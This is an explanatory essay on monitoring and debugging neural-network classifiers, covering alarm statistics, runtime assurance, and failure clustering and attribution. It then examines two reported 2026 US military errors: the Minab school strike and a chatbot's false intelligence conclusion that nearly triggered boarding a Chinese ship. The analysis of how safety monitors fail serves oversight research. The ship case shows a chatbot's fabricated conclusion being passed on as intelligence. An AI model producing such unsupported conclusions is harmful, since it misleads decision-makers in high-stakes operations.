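Geographic rules compare a proposed target with a map. Targeting experts have suggested automatic checks against public services such as Google Maps to flag anomalies for human review, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets but missed*. Such a check could catch an error in the military's own database, unless the public map contained the same mistake.

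These alarms are easy to explain, because a person wrote the rule and the software can display it with the measurement that broke it. An operator who reads "vehicle 7 metres long, launcher at least 11" has a specific reason to doubt the label. But the rule does not explain why the network chose "launcher", and it does not catch a lorry mislabelled as a launcher if the lorry is the right length and parked in a plausible place.

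### How many alarms are real

Suppose a classifier gets 1 per cent of its outputs wrong. A monitor catches 95 per cent of these errors and raises false alarms on 5 per cent of the correct outputs. The result for 10,000 outputs is as follows.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Correct output | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms, about 16 per cent, are for actual errors. Errors are so rare that even a low rate of false alarms on correct outputs produces far more alarms than the errors do.

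An operator who rejected every flagged label would discard about five correct labels for each wrong one. Operators might also get used to false alarms and ignore every alarm, which would lose the benefit of the monitor, and automation bias makes this more likely. Checking each flagged label is more sensible but takes time. If the classifier labels 2,000 vehicles a day, the monitor raises about 118 alarms, and spending three minutes on each would take almost six hours.

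The absence of an alarm is more informative in this example, since it lowers the chance of an error from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,900. The share of alarms that are real also depends on conditions. If low sun raises the classifier's error rate to 40 per cent and the monitor works as well as before, 93 per cent of alarms are real.

Designers can make alarms more trustworthy by requiring two monitors to agree. If the second monitor has the same error rates as the first and their mistakes are independent, 78 per cent of joint alarms are real, and the pair still catches 90 per cent of errors. But independence is hard to achieve, for the same reason as with two classifiers.

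### Measured performance in aviation and driving

Real monitors usually do worse than the one in this example. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes three monitors for a network trained to find runways in simulated landing images. The network made errors on 20.2 per cent of 2,212 test images, which showed 79 runways that were not in its training images. The first monitor checked whether the aircraft was within its permitted range of positions and angles. The second checked for unusual brightness, colour saturation, detail or number of edges in the image. The third compared values computed near the end of the network with the values computed there for correct detections in training.

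| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected, as a share of all images | Alarms that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating limits | 23% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Image statistics | 20% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Network's internal values | 20% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three together | 48% | 31.1% | 24% |

The first and last columns of percentages follow from the published results. The network was wrong on about 20 per cent of images, so if a monitor had rejected images at random, about 20 per cent of its rejections would have been correct. The operating limits and image statistics did barely better. Dario and colleagues deliberately used simple monitors, and others may do better. They conclude that false alarms still block too many correct outputs for safety-critical use.

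When the researchers added heavy noise to the images, the network was wrong on 81.6 per cent of them. The monitor that used the network's internal values caught errors on only 4.7 per cent of all images, or about one error in seventeen, because the noise had disturbed those values too. The image-statistics monitor caught every error, but only because it rejected every image. With a medium level of "frosted" blur, the network was wrong on 38.6 per cent of images. The image-statistics monitor rejected about as many images as it had without the blur and caught fewer than one error in six.

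*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) found that unfamiliar images did not predict failure in one of two driving tasks. In that task, a network planned a car's path for the next three seconds. The researchers counted a failure if the path was on average more than two metres from the one a human driver had taken, or if it caused a collision that the driver had avoided. They scored each monitor by the probability that it gave a random failure a higher risk score than a random success, so guessing would score 0.5.

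A monitor that measured how unusual the front-camera images were scored 0.500. A monitor trained on past failures, using only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path, scored 0.900. Adding the planner's internal activations did not improve the score (0.890). In the other task, mapping the lanes, unusual activations did help predict errors, but a monitor that used only the finished map was again better.

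A useful monitor may not need access to a network's weights, which is encouraging for armed forces that buy networks from companies. When Advani and colleagues discarded the 20 per cent of frames with the highest risk scores, the failure rate fell from 31 per cent across all frames to 17 per cent among the rest. These figures imply that almost 90 per cent of the discarded frames were failures. However, failures were very common in this test, and if the planner rarely failed, a much larger share of the same monitor's alarms would be false.

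An average score can also hide a weakness. The best monitors scored above 0.9 at predicting when the planned path would end in the wrong direction, but did little better than chance on sharp curves, where a warning mattered most. Their overall scores were high because such errors occur mostly in turns, and the monitors had largely learned to distinguish turns from straight driving.

Some newer driving models also explain their actions in writing. *Lost in Fog* (2026) tested an alarm based on how these explanations changed when researchers added noise to the camera images. With mild noise, the alarm caught 78.7 per cent of unsafe events, with a false-alarm rate of 4.1 per cent. With severe noise, it caught 63.3 per cent, and the false-alarm rate rose to 27.1 per cent. The model continued to produce fluent explanations even though its planned path had gone wrong. The test also compared each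 noisy image with a clean copy, which a vehicle on the road would not have.

### A simple controller that takes over

Runtime assurance acts on the vehicle instead of alerting a person. A monitor watches the main controller, which may be a pilot or a neural network, and a simpler backup takes over when the system approaches a limit. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the backup only has to keep the system safe, not do everything the main controller can. This makes the backup much easier to verify.

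The backup must take over early enough to prevent a breach of the limit. Suppose a drone flies towards the edge of its permitted area at 20 metres per second and can slow down by 5 metres per second every second. It needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If switching to the backup takes half a second, the drone covers another 10 metres, so the backup must take over at least 50 metres from the edge. The calculation is the same whether the main controller is a pilot or a neural network of any size.

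The US Air Force already uses such a system to keep its F-16s from hitting the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how, in May 2016, it saved a student pilot who had passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system then rolled it level and pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system contains no neural network. Its designers made it wait until after a pilot would normally have reacted, according to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023). The delay reduces needless interventions but leaves a smaller safety margin.

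A newer system gradually mixes the backup's commands with the pilot's as the aircraft approaches a limit. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues tested it in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), covering 14 scenarios over five flights on the X-62A, a modified F-16. The aircraft stayed within its limits on altitude, location and g-force even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a related system with a neural network flying the aircraft, but only in simulation. AI agents have also flown the real X-62A, with a safety pilot on board to take over (DARPA, 2023).

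Runtime assurance shows an investigator exactly why it intervened (for example, "predicted to cross the boundary in two seconds"), but not why the network steered towards the boundary. Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime assurance cannot replace confidence in the main controller.

The limits that runtime monitors enforce mostly concern the vehicle's movements. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that existing systems concentrate on things like collisions and road boundaries rather than on whether a higher-level command makes sense. A drone could therefore obey every limit on speed, height and location while guiding a missile to a civilian lorry.

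A similar safeguard for the classifier would need a simple, verified way to recognise a launcher, which would make the network unnecessary. The available fallback is to withhold the label or hold fire. This would have spared the lorry, but it could be fatal for an air-defence crew when a real missile is one minute away.

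## Finding the cause from recorded failures

An investigator of the lorry strike who has only one wrong label can suspect the glare, the tarpaulin, the camera angle or the shadow under the load, and has to test each one by editing the frame. Two hundred wrong labels from the same classifier make the cause easier to find, because anything that produced many of them should appear as a feature the pictures share. Engineers can look for that feature without being able to interpret the network's weights.

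### Grouping the errors

Much of the work on grouping comes from the University of Luxembourg, where Hazem Fahmy, Mohammed Attaoui, Fabrizio Pastore, Lionel Briand and others worked with IEE Sensing, which develops sensors for cars. Their first method, HUDD, calculates how relevant each neuron was to each wrong output and groups images with similar patterns of relevance. It needs access to the network's internals, which a buyer may not have. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) presents a successor, SAFE, that needs only the images.

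SAFE runs every image that caused an error through VGG16, a standard network already trained on everyday photographs. VGG16 turns each image into 512 numbers, which a statistical step compresses to 256. Each image is then a point, and similar images lie close together. An algorithm called DBSCAN groups the points in crowded regions into clusters and sets isolated points aside as noise. An engineer looks at a few images from each cluster and identifies what they have in common.

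To test whether people can name clusters, the researchers showed 19 doctoral students images from random clusters and asked them to pick the right description from a list. When shown five images, 89 per cent picked correctly, compared with 74 per cent when shown fifteen, though with so few participants the difference could be due to chance. The task was easier than an investigator's, because an investigator won't have a list that includes the right description.

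The researchers tried SAFE on six networks, each of which had made about 500 to 5,600 errors. They then used the clusters to choose new images for retraining. For comparison, they also retrained each network on new images chosen at random.

| Network's task | Clusters | Accuracy before | After retraining with SAFE | After retraining on random images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of gaze | 25 | 96.0% | 96.7% | 95.8% |
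| Eyes open or closed | 26 | 88.0% | 96.3% | 92.3% |
| Head position | 24 | 44.1% | 69.6% | 66.3% |
| Points on the face | 64 | 45.0% | 79.2% | 73.8% |
| Traffic signs | 9 | 81.7% | 93.5% | 92.7% |
| Glasses or no glasses | 2 | 84.1% | 97.1% | 96.7% |

In the last four rows, random images produced between 84 and 96 per cent of the gain. Most of the improvement in those rows came from having more data, so it is weak evidence that the clusters had identified the right causes.

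Better evidence comes from errors whose cause the researchers planted. In *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023), Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues took images that a network had got right and darkened them, blurred them or drew a face mask on them until the network failed. They then compared 99 combinations of techniques for clustering the images. With the best combinations, on average 94.3 per cent of the images in a cluster had the same planted cause, and 96.7 per cent of the causes had their own cluster. The best combination again used VGG16 and DBSCAN.

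Rare causes were harder to find. The best combination found every cause that accounted for more than 18 per cent of the failures, but only 85 per cent of the less frequent ones. No combination did well on causes that accounted for less than 5 per cent, because DBSCAN forms clusters only where points are crowded together. If only three pictures in the log show a lorry with a tarpaulin at dusk, DBSCAN may discard all three as noise.

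*CAFD* (2026) points out that a single fault can make many inputs fail, so counting clusters also gives a better idea of how much is wrong with a network than counting errors. For a system that acts over time, it may be better to compare failures by where they began than by how they ended. *Zetta ζ* (2026) groups failed robot runs by the point where they first diverge from successful ones. By this method, if a drone lost sight of a vehicle behind a building and then followed a different one, the run would be grouped with others in which the drone lost its target, whatever it did afterwards.

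Newer systems use a language model for the naming. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) used one model to describe the likely cause of each failure from recordings, and another to sort the descriptions into named groups. The descriptions matched those of human experts 76 per cent of the time on 100 simulated kitchen accidents, but only 57 per cent of the time on 30 recordings of a real robot. Gupta and colleagues warn that such models can give plausible but incorrect explanations.

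The groups were still useful. For a simulated robot that kept colliding with things in an office, they included thin protruding objects, blank walls and narrow gaps. Collecting 40,000 new training samples in such places reduced the robot's failure rate from 46 to 18 per cent, while the same number of samples from all over the building reduced it only to 34 per cent. Knowing the kind of failure made a large difference to the repair here, unlike in most of the Luxembourg tests.

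### Searching a simulator for the conditions

*Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2022) replaces a cluster name such as "low light, from above" with a rule that gives numbers for how low the light is and how steep the camera angle is. The method, SEDE, needs a simulator that can draw the scene with any chosen light, camera position and other settings.

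SEDE searches the simulator's settings with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the most promising settings, recombines them and varies them slightly. It first looks for a varied set of artificial images that resemble those in a cluster, then moves from these towards images that the network gets wrong. For each of those, it looks for a very similar image that the network gets right. A program then compares the settings behind the two groups of images and writes a rule that separates them, such as "head turned by more than 60 degrees and light from an angle above 45 degrees".

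The researchers applied SEDE to three networks that judge head position or find points on a face. The networks' errors on real photographs formed 31 clusters, and the simulator could produce matching images for 27. SEDE found no failures for one of these, possibly because jewellery had caused the errors and the simulator could not draw it, so SEDE produced rules for the other 26. The researchers then generated 500 new images to fit each rule. For 25 of the rules, the network did significantly worse on these images than on random ones, and for one rule accuracy fell from 87 to 6.2 per cent.

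Retraining on images that fitted the rules raised the three networks' accuracy by 4.5, 6.1 and 18.7 percentage points. Retraining on random simulator images made two of the networks less accurate and improved the third by only 4.5 points. The rules evidently described image features that affected accuracy, but the researchers tested them on simulated faces, and the real photographs for the two head-position networks showed two people, one for training and one for testing. The method is also slow. The first of its three searches took 40 hours with a simple simulator and 200 hours with a more realistic one.

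For the lorry's classifier, such a rule might be "sun lower than 12 degrees, camera within 20 degrees of vertical, rolled load on the roof". A commander could use it to estimate how often these conditions occur together. If the sun is that low for 12.5 per cent of flying time, 30 per cent of views are that steep and one lorry in ten carries a rolled load, then about 0.4 per cent of lorry sightings (0.125 × 0.3 × 0.1) meet all three conditions, provided that they are independent. But if the simulator has no tarpaulins, no rule will mention them, just as the jewellery remained undiscovered.

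### The cause of one particular error

A rule about when errors are likely does not establish why the classifier mislabelled this lorry, because the frame may fit the rule even though something else caused the label. Theories of actual causality deal with single past events like this one.

By the usual test, which the philosopher David Lewis made precise, A caused B if both happened and B would not have happened without A. This test fails in some simple cases. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken it, so by this test she did not cause the break. Similarly, if two arsonists each drop a match in a forest and either match would have been enough to start the fire, then by this test neither arsonist caused it.

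The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a less strict test. Roughly, an event is a cause if the outcome depends on it when certain other facts are held fixed or set aside. Billy's rock never touched the bottle. If that fact is held fixed and Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle stays intact, so her throw was a cause. If one arsonist's match is set aside, the fire depends on the other's, so each match was a cause. The full definition restricts which facts may change, so that Billy's throw does not also count as a cause.

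Suppose that an engineer replays the lorry's frame with the tarpaulin, the glare or both edited out:

| Tarpaulin | Glare | Confidence in "launcher" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.94 | Launcher |
| No | Yes | 0.81 | Launcher |
| Yes | No | 0.76 | Launcher |
| No | No | 0.20 | Lorry |

By the usual test, neither the tarpaulin nor the glare caused the label, because removing either one alone leaves the label unchanged. By Halpern and Pearl's test, both caused it, because once either is removed, the label depends on the other. A related measure, the degree of responsibility, is one divided by the smallest number of factors, including the one in question, whose removal would change the outcome. Here that number is two, so the tarpaulin and the glare each have a degree of responsibility of one half. A lens hood alone would therefore not have saved this lorry, and neither would training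 pictures that only corrected the network's mistake about tarpaulins.

*Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, by Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), extends this approach from single images to a moving machine. A neural network steers a simulated car along a track with obstacles, using images from a laser scanner. After a crash, their software looks for the smallest set of obstacles that still reproduces the crash when all the others are removed.

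For a moving car, an explanation must meet two more conditions. It can include only obstacles that the car observed, even if others stood on the track. The repeated crash must also be of the same kind as the original, which here means a collision with the same obstacle. In one example, the car still crashes after an obstacle is removed, but into something else, so the remaining obstacles do not explain the original accident.

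The first algorithm tries every combination of observed obstacles. This guarantees the smallest explanation, but ten obstacles require 2¹⁰ = 1,024 simulator runs. The second algorithm estimates each obstacle's responsibility by removing random groups of obstacles, 200 times in the version below. It then puts obstacles back in order of responsibility until the same crash recurs, and finally tries to shorten the list. The tests of both algorithms used 32 crashes, eight for each number of obstacles. The figures are medians.

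| Obstacles on the track | Obstacles in the explanation | Runs, trying everything | Runs, guided by responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 64 | 237 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 192 | 342 |
| 12 | 3 | 1,024 | 335 |
| 15 | 3 | 1,152 | 399 |

The guided search found equally short explanations but saved effort only on the more crowded tracks. Skipping the final shortening step cut the work to about 206 runs but produced lists of 5 to 7.5 obstacles.

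These explanations name obstacles that were sufficient for a crash, but removing those obstacles would not necessarily have prevented it. For the lorry, "the tarpaulin" would be a complete explanation because the tarpaulin alone is enough to produce the "launcher" label, yet removing it changes nothing while the glare remains. Elimelech and colleagues acknowledge that necessary causes may suit failures better and leave them for later work. An investigator can already find both kinds of cause from a full table like the one for the lorry. Testing every combination of ten suspected features takes 1,024 edited frames, which a classifier can process in minutes, though making the edits look real would take much longer.

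This is the only approach here that needs just one recorded error, but it can only find causes that someone has listed as candidates. It also explains errors only in terms of the network's input. For example, it can show that two obstacles led to a crash, but not why the network steered badly between them.

### Tracing an error to the training data

An engineer who wants to know why the network confuses tarpaulins with missile tubes may look for the training pictures that caused the error. The engineer could remove one picture, retrain the network and check whether the label changes. Testing each of a million pictures this way would take a million training runs.

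Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. For a training example z and an output z′, the score is

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the training error, and ∇L lists the rates at which it changes with each weight. The Hessian, H, describes how those rates change, and so how far the weights would shift if z were removed. A high score means that removing z should make the network less likely to produce the output.

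Suppose a toy classifier gives every vehicle with a rolled load the same launcher score, the average of its training labels (1 for a launcher, 0 for a lorry). With three launchers and one lorry in the training set, the score is 0.75. Without one of the launchers it would be 0.67, and without the lorry it would be 1. The influence approximation gives 0.69 and 0.94, so it gets the direction right but underestimates the change. All four labels are correct, so the remedy is to add more lorries with rolled loads. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) applies influence functions to robots and uses a variant that estimates the effect of adding an example before anyone trains on it.

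The approximation is less well justified for real networks. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues note in *Under the Influence* (2026) that the formula assumes training has reached a true minimum of the error, which rarely happens. Even removing an example and retraining the network can give different answers from one training run to the next, and it can miss the joint effect of many similar examples.

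To test whether the scores are still useful, they trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern. This confirmed which behaviour the models had learned from those sentences. They then checked whether those sentences received high influence scores. On average the high-scoring examples were relevant, but many did not contain the fact or pattern itself.

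Many intelligence reports may repeat one claim, which is a serious problem for tracing a model's error to its training data. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on invented facts, so they knew which documents it had learned each fact from. When a single document stated a fact, a method called TRAK found it about 90 per cent of the time. When 50 documents did, TRAK found less than 10 per cent of them. The success rate of another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70 to 45 per cent. Keyword search did well throughout, helped by the distinctive names in the invented facts.

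Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to averaging over whole documents when only a few words in each state the fact. Scoring only the most influential words, and changing how the method treats words the model predicts confidently, raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points. Someone investigating a false claim in an intelligence summary should probably still start with a keyword search of the training data, if the company that built the model allows it.

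Confirming any of these estimates takes many training runs. *LoRIF* (2026) reports using 2,550 to measure the effect of removing 50 individual examples from a small language model's training data. The estimates can also track the measured effects only loosely. In *RL-IF* (2026), the correlation between estimated and measured effects ranged from 0.46 to 0.69, depending on the method, for a program that learns a small game by trial and error.

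Data attribution looks more promising for finding sabotage, because an attacker who poisons the training data adds a group of examples that have a common effect. The method in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) recovered the planted examples in controlled attacks.

### Finding enough failures in wartime

If the analysis shows that the errors occur at dusk, in views from above, when a tarpaulin is present, people can act on it immediately without knowing what any neuron does. A commander can order that nobody act on a "launcher" label during the last hour of daylight without confirmation from a second sensor, and an engineer knows which pictures to collect.

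Collecting enough confirmed failures to cluster is difficult. The six networks in the 2023 comparison by Attaoui and colleagues each had between 444 and 7,169 failures in their test sets, all with known correct answers. The American task force on the Patriot had three incidents. After a strike, often nobody on the ground can or will report what the vehicle was. If a unit has confirmed 40 wrong labels and tarpaulins at dusk caused two of them, that cause accounts for 5 per cent of the failures, which is around the point where clustering stops being reliable.

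Most errors, however, do not end in a strike. A classifier that labels 2,000 vehicles a day and gets 1 per cent wrong makes 600 errors a month. Some of these come to light when an operator rejects the label, or when it conflicts with data from a second sensor or a later pass. If the unit using the classifier confirms one error in ten, it gains 60 examples a month, and units with the same version of the network can pool their examples. In a civilian precedent from road safety, Gupta and colleagues grouped 1,500 dashcam videos of collisions and near misses into categories that closely matched those of American traffic-safety researchers.

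Near misses on the road are easier to recognise, though, because the video usually shows what nearly happened. A wrong label becomes a near miss only when someone notices it. Operators are likely to catch the less convincing errors, and the errors that lead to strikes may be the ones that looked right to everybody. Clusters built from rejected labels could therefore leave out the most dangerous cause.

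On a test range, a team knows what every vehicle is, including those that would fool an operator. The team could park the same lorry with a tarpaulin, with crates and with an empty bed, and fly over it at six sun heights and five camera angles, giving 90 combinations. Each pass would yield thousands of nearly identical frames, so the team should count passes rather than frames.

A test range contains only the vehicles, loads and terrain that someone thought to include, and an enemy's improvised camouflage is unlikely to be among them. Errors from the field, even a few, are the best guide to what to add. For example, two lorries mislabelled at dusk are too few to form a cluster, but they justify a test flight past a lorry at sunset, with and without a tarpaulin over it.

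## Two incidents of 2026 and what could be explained about them

On consecutive days in September 2026, American news organisations published detailed accounts of two military errors from earlier that year. CNN described how a false intelligence report nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship, and Bloomberg described why an American missile had hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Both accounts relied on officials and others who knew of the events, not on a published inquiry. Many outlets repeated the two stories, but articles that only relay an account do not independently confirm it.

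### The strike on the school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood inside the same walled compound as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that the building once belonged to the base but became a school, with its own fence, more than ten years ago. Most reports call it a girls' school, but boys also attended.

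On 28 February, the first day of the war, bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., and teachers in Minab phoned parents to collect their children. Many children were still waiting when missiles hit the compound at around 10:45, a time the provincial governor gave in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Reuters found signs of at least seven explosions along a line about 325 metres long, and evidence of at least one American Tomahawk cruise missile, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. Hits on a row of separate buildings suggest a planned attack on each rather than one stray missile. A US official also told the Associated Press that the people who developed the targets did not know the building was a school. The error therefore probably occurred before the launch rather than in the missile's guidance.

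Iranian officials say more than 175 children and teachers died in the strike, as Stewart and Ali report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). Iranian state media gave 168, and Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 in March. The monitoring group Airwars identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or under, and puts the total between 157 and 168. Its count is the best supported because it is based on identified individuals, whereas the Iranian government controlled most of the other information and used the deaths in its propaganda.

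### How a school stayed on the target list

The known chain of errors begins years before the war and mostly concerns records.

| Step | What reportedly happened | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | US records listed the building as an Iranian naval facility | Outdated entry |
| Correction, 2019 | An analyst noticed changes at the site and noted them in a tool with no link to the target database | Information that did not reach its users |
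| Later reviews | People reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database | Human and organisational |
| Imagery | Planners used satellite images that were seven years old | Outdated input |
| Maven Smart System | Some Central Command staff expected the platform to flag outdated information | Automation bias |
| Approval | Commanders approved the strike, and it is unclear whether anyone carried out an optional check of the intelligence | Human and organisational |

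Most of these details come from a Los Angeles Times investigation, which The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises. The central target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. During operations in Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was already 10 or 20 years old, so the entry for Minab was not an isolated case.

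The compound was probably a "deliberate target", one that planners choose in advance. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the usual procedure for such targets. Central Command keeps a list of them, compiled over decades and open to scrutiny by military lawyers. In the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, human reviewers recheck each target. If something seems odd, they can request a computer-vision comparison of old and new satellite images. Nobody has said publicly whether the reviewers requested one for Minab.

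A shortage of trained people is a better explanation than the volume of targets. CSIS says that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Rechecking 1,000 sites at 15 minutes each would take 250 hours, which 21 analysts could do in one 12-hour shift. That is a modest effort for sites that had been on a list for years. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that he could barely find people for targeting jobs in 2017. He also said that there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

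The age of the images does not by itself explain the mistake. Images that were seven years old in 2026 would date from about 2019, when the building had already been a school for several years. CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster's summary of the September account, reports that commercial images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. If the planners' images were equally clear, they showed a school too. Either their images were poorer, or someone looked at them and missed the signs of a school, or the press accounts describe different sets of images. An investigator could quickly find out which by checking the target's file.

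Each failure in the table appears to be a cause in the ordinary sense that, without it, the school would not have been struck directly. If the 2019 note had reached the database, or a reviewer had recognised the pitch, planners would presumably have removed the school from the list, as Albergotti's sources say they do once they identify one. The invented lorry error was different, because removing only the glare or only the tarpaulin left the label unchanged. In Minab, any one working check might have prevented a direct strike on the school, but it would not necessarily have protected everyone inside, because the neighbouring buildings would have stayed on the list.

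### Changing accounts of the cause

Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial military inquiry had found US forces likely responsible. A formal investigation followed within a week. Michigan Public reported that it would take months and include interviews with planners, commanders and the people who carried out the strike.

The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that investigators had examined whether AI models or data-processing programs had caused the mistake. According to Gizmodo, officials told the newspaper that this was "unlikely" and that human error was the more probable cause. The Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the building as a target and passed the label to Central Command, but investigators did not yet fully understand how the outdated information had been passed on.

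A week later, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who gather intelligence and compile target lists. Albergotti adds that an AI would probably not have made this error, since a simple internet search could have found the school. That is plausible but untested. The school had a public website, and a program might have found it if someone had set it to search for every target's address. But Maven already included a language model in February, and there is no public report that it gave a warning.

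In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) places the strike in a longer series of American targeting errors. American forces killed at least 42 people in an attack on an Afghan medical facility in 2015, and ten civilians in a 2021 strike on people they had misidentified. These cases show that a military can make grave targeting errors without Maven's current tools, but they don't rule out that those tools contributed to the 2026 strike.

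By July, the US official who spoke to the Associated Press had said that one analyst identified the school as early as seven years before, but that the discovery had not spread widely enough among intelligence and military staffs. A former official blamed recent cuts to the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which had been updating the lists of places that US forces must not strike. Wes Bryant, who used to work there, said it was well known that the main list was out of date. The cuts came years after the analyst's 2019 note, so they cannot explain why it did not reach enough staff, but they may have removed a late chance to correct the error.

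*Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account of 19 September for Ukrainian readers. According to CCTV's summary, the account added that Pentagon investigators had found that over-reliance on AI contributed to the incident, along with poor intelligence and old images. Some people at Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence about potential targets. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence.

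This is closer to the March accounts than the headlines suggest. If an analyst wrongly expects a program to give a warning, the error is human, and the program may have worked exactly as its designers intended. Palantir's reply is also consistent with what the officials said, because staff can expect a function that a company never promised. The training materials and the contract would show what Maven's users had reason to believe.

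Over-reliance of this kind is an error of omission, and the absence of an alert is informative only if something is checking the entries. Suppose that 10 per cent of target entries are out of date, and a monitor catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. An entry without an alert then has only about a 0.6 per cent chance of being out of date. If there is no monitor, the chance is still 10 per cent, but an analyst who believes there is one will act as if it were 0.6 per cent.

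A basic check for old data does not require a neural network. A program could flag any entry whose last observation was more than two years old. It would have to use the observation date rather than the date of the last review, because people had reviewed the Minab building several times.

### Whether a network contributed to the Minab error

The evidence so far indicates that the fault lay in the database and in the people and procedures that should have corrected it. No public evidence shows that a neural network classified the school as a military building. Reports about the AI involved conflict. The Decoder writes that Claude, the language model then built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. CSIS gives a figure close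 to 1,000, but it counts targets struck with Maven's help, not targets suggested by a model.

A network could still have influenced the strike without mislabelling anything. Klare reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) that senior officials said the Pentagon used Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. If the software ranked the compound highly, it may have affected the timing of the strike, even though the false entry was much older.

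The value of reading a network depends on what it did with this target:

| What a network may have done | What analysis of it could show | Where the fault would lie |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Records and people |
| Summarised or ranked the false entry | That the entry led to the output | Mainly records |
| Examined a recent image and reported no change | Whether it registered the pitch and painted walls, and why it ignored them | Network, along with the records |

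The second row could mislead a hurried investigator. Tracing might faithfully show that the words "naval facility" led to a high priority but leave the main question open, because the network would have responded sensibly to a false statement. The third row is the only one where methods for testing a vision network, such as editing the pitch out of the picture, would reveal something that the files could not.

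Maven's logs should show which row applies, provided they include the outputs for this target, the images and documents behind those outputs, and a record of what each reviewer opened. Military Times cites older Pentagon data in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in poor conditions, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. These figures would matter if a vision model had examined the school. The sky over Minab was clear that morning, but the planners used images from earlier days.

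If investigators suspect the language model after reading the logs, they will need the version that was running in February, which the Pentagon has since replaced. The replacement could hinder an inquiry, although Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in October that it had no operational impact, according to Stan.

Ordinary records exposed the error, including an analyst's note, archived satellite images, the school's own website and the history of a database entry. CCTV reported that, according to officials involved in the internal inquiry, some people in the Pentagon knew within hours that the United States was responsible. It took much longer to establish how the information had failed to reach the planners. Much remains unknown to the public, including how many missiles hit the school and whether anyone used the optional check.

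In November, Shabibi (2026) argued in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that there is no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. This is a fair challenge to Maven's promoters, but it cannot establish what happened in Minab. Civilian deaths can also rise because forces carry out more strikes or choose targets closer to homes, and a trend across many strikes does not show what caused the deaths in any one of them.

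### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the Chinese ship case, a neural network did produce the false statement. Lillis and Cohen reported for CNN that an intelligence report circulated across the US military in the spring, during the war with Iran. It identified a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepted signals and produced the false conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to put this answer into the military's usual report format.

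Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the intelligence behind the report. They found that a chatbot had supplied the conclusion and misidentified the cargo, and they stopped the operation. One of CNN's four sources said the episode "almost started a war". Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

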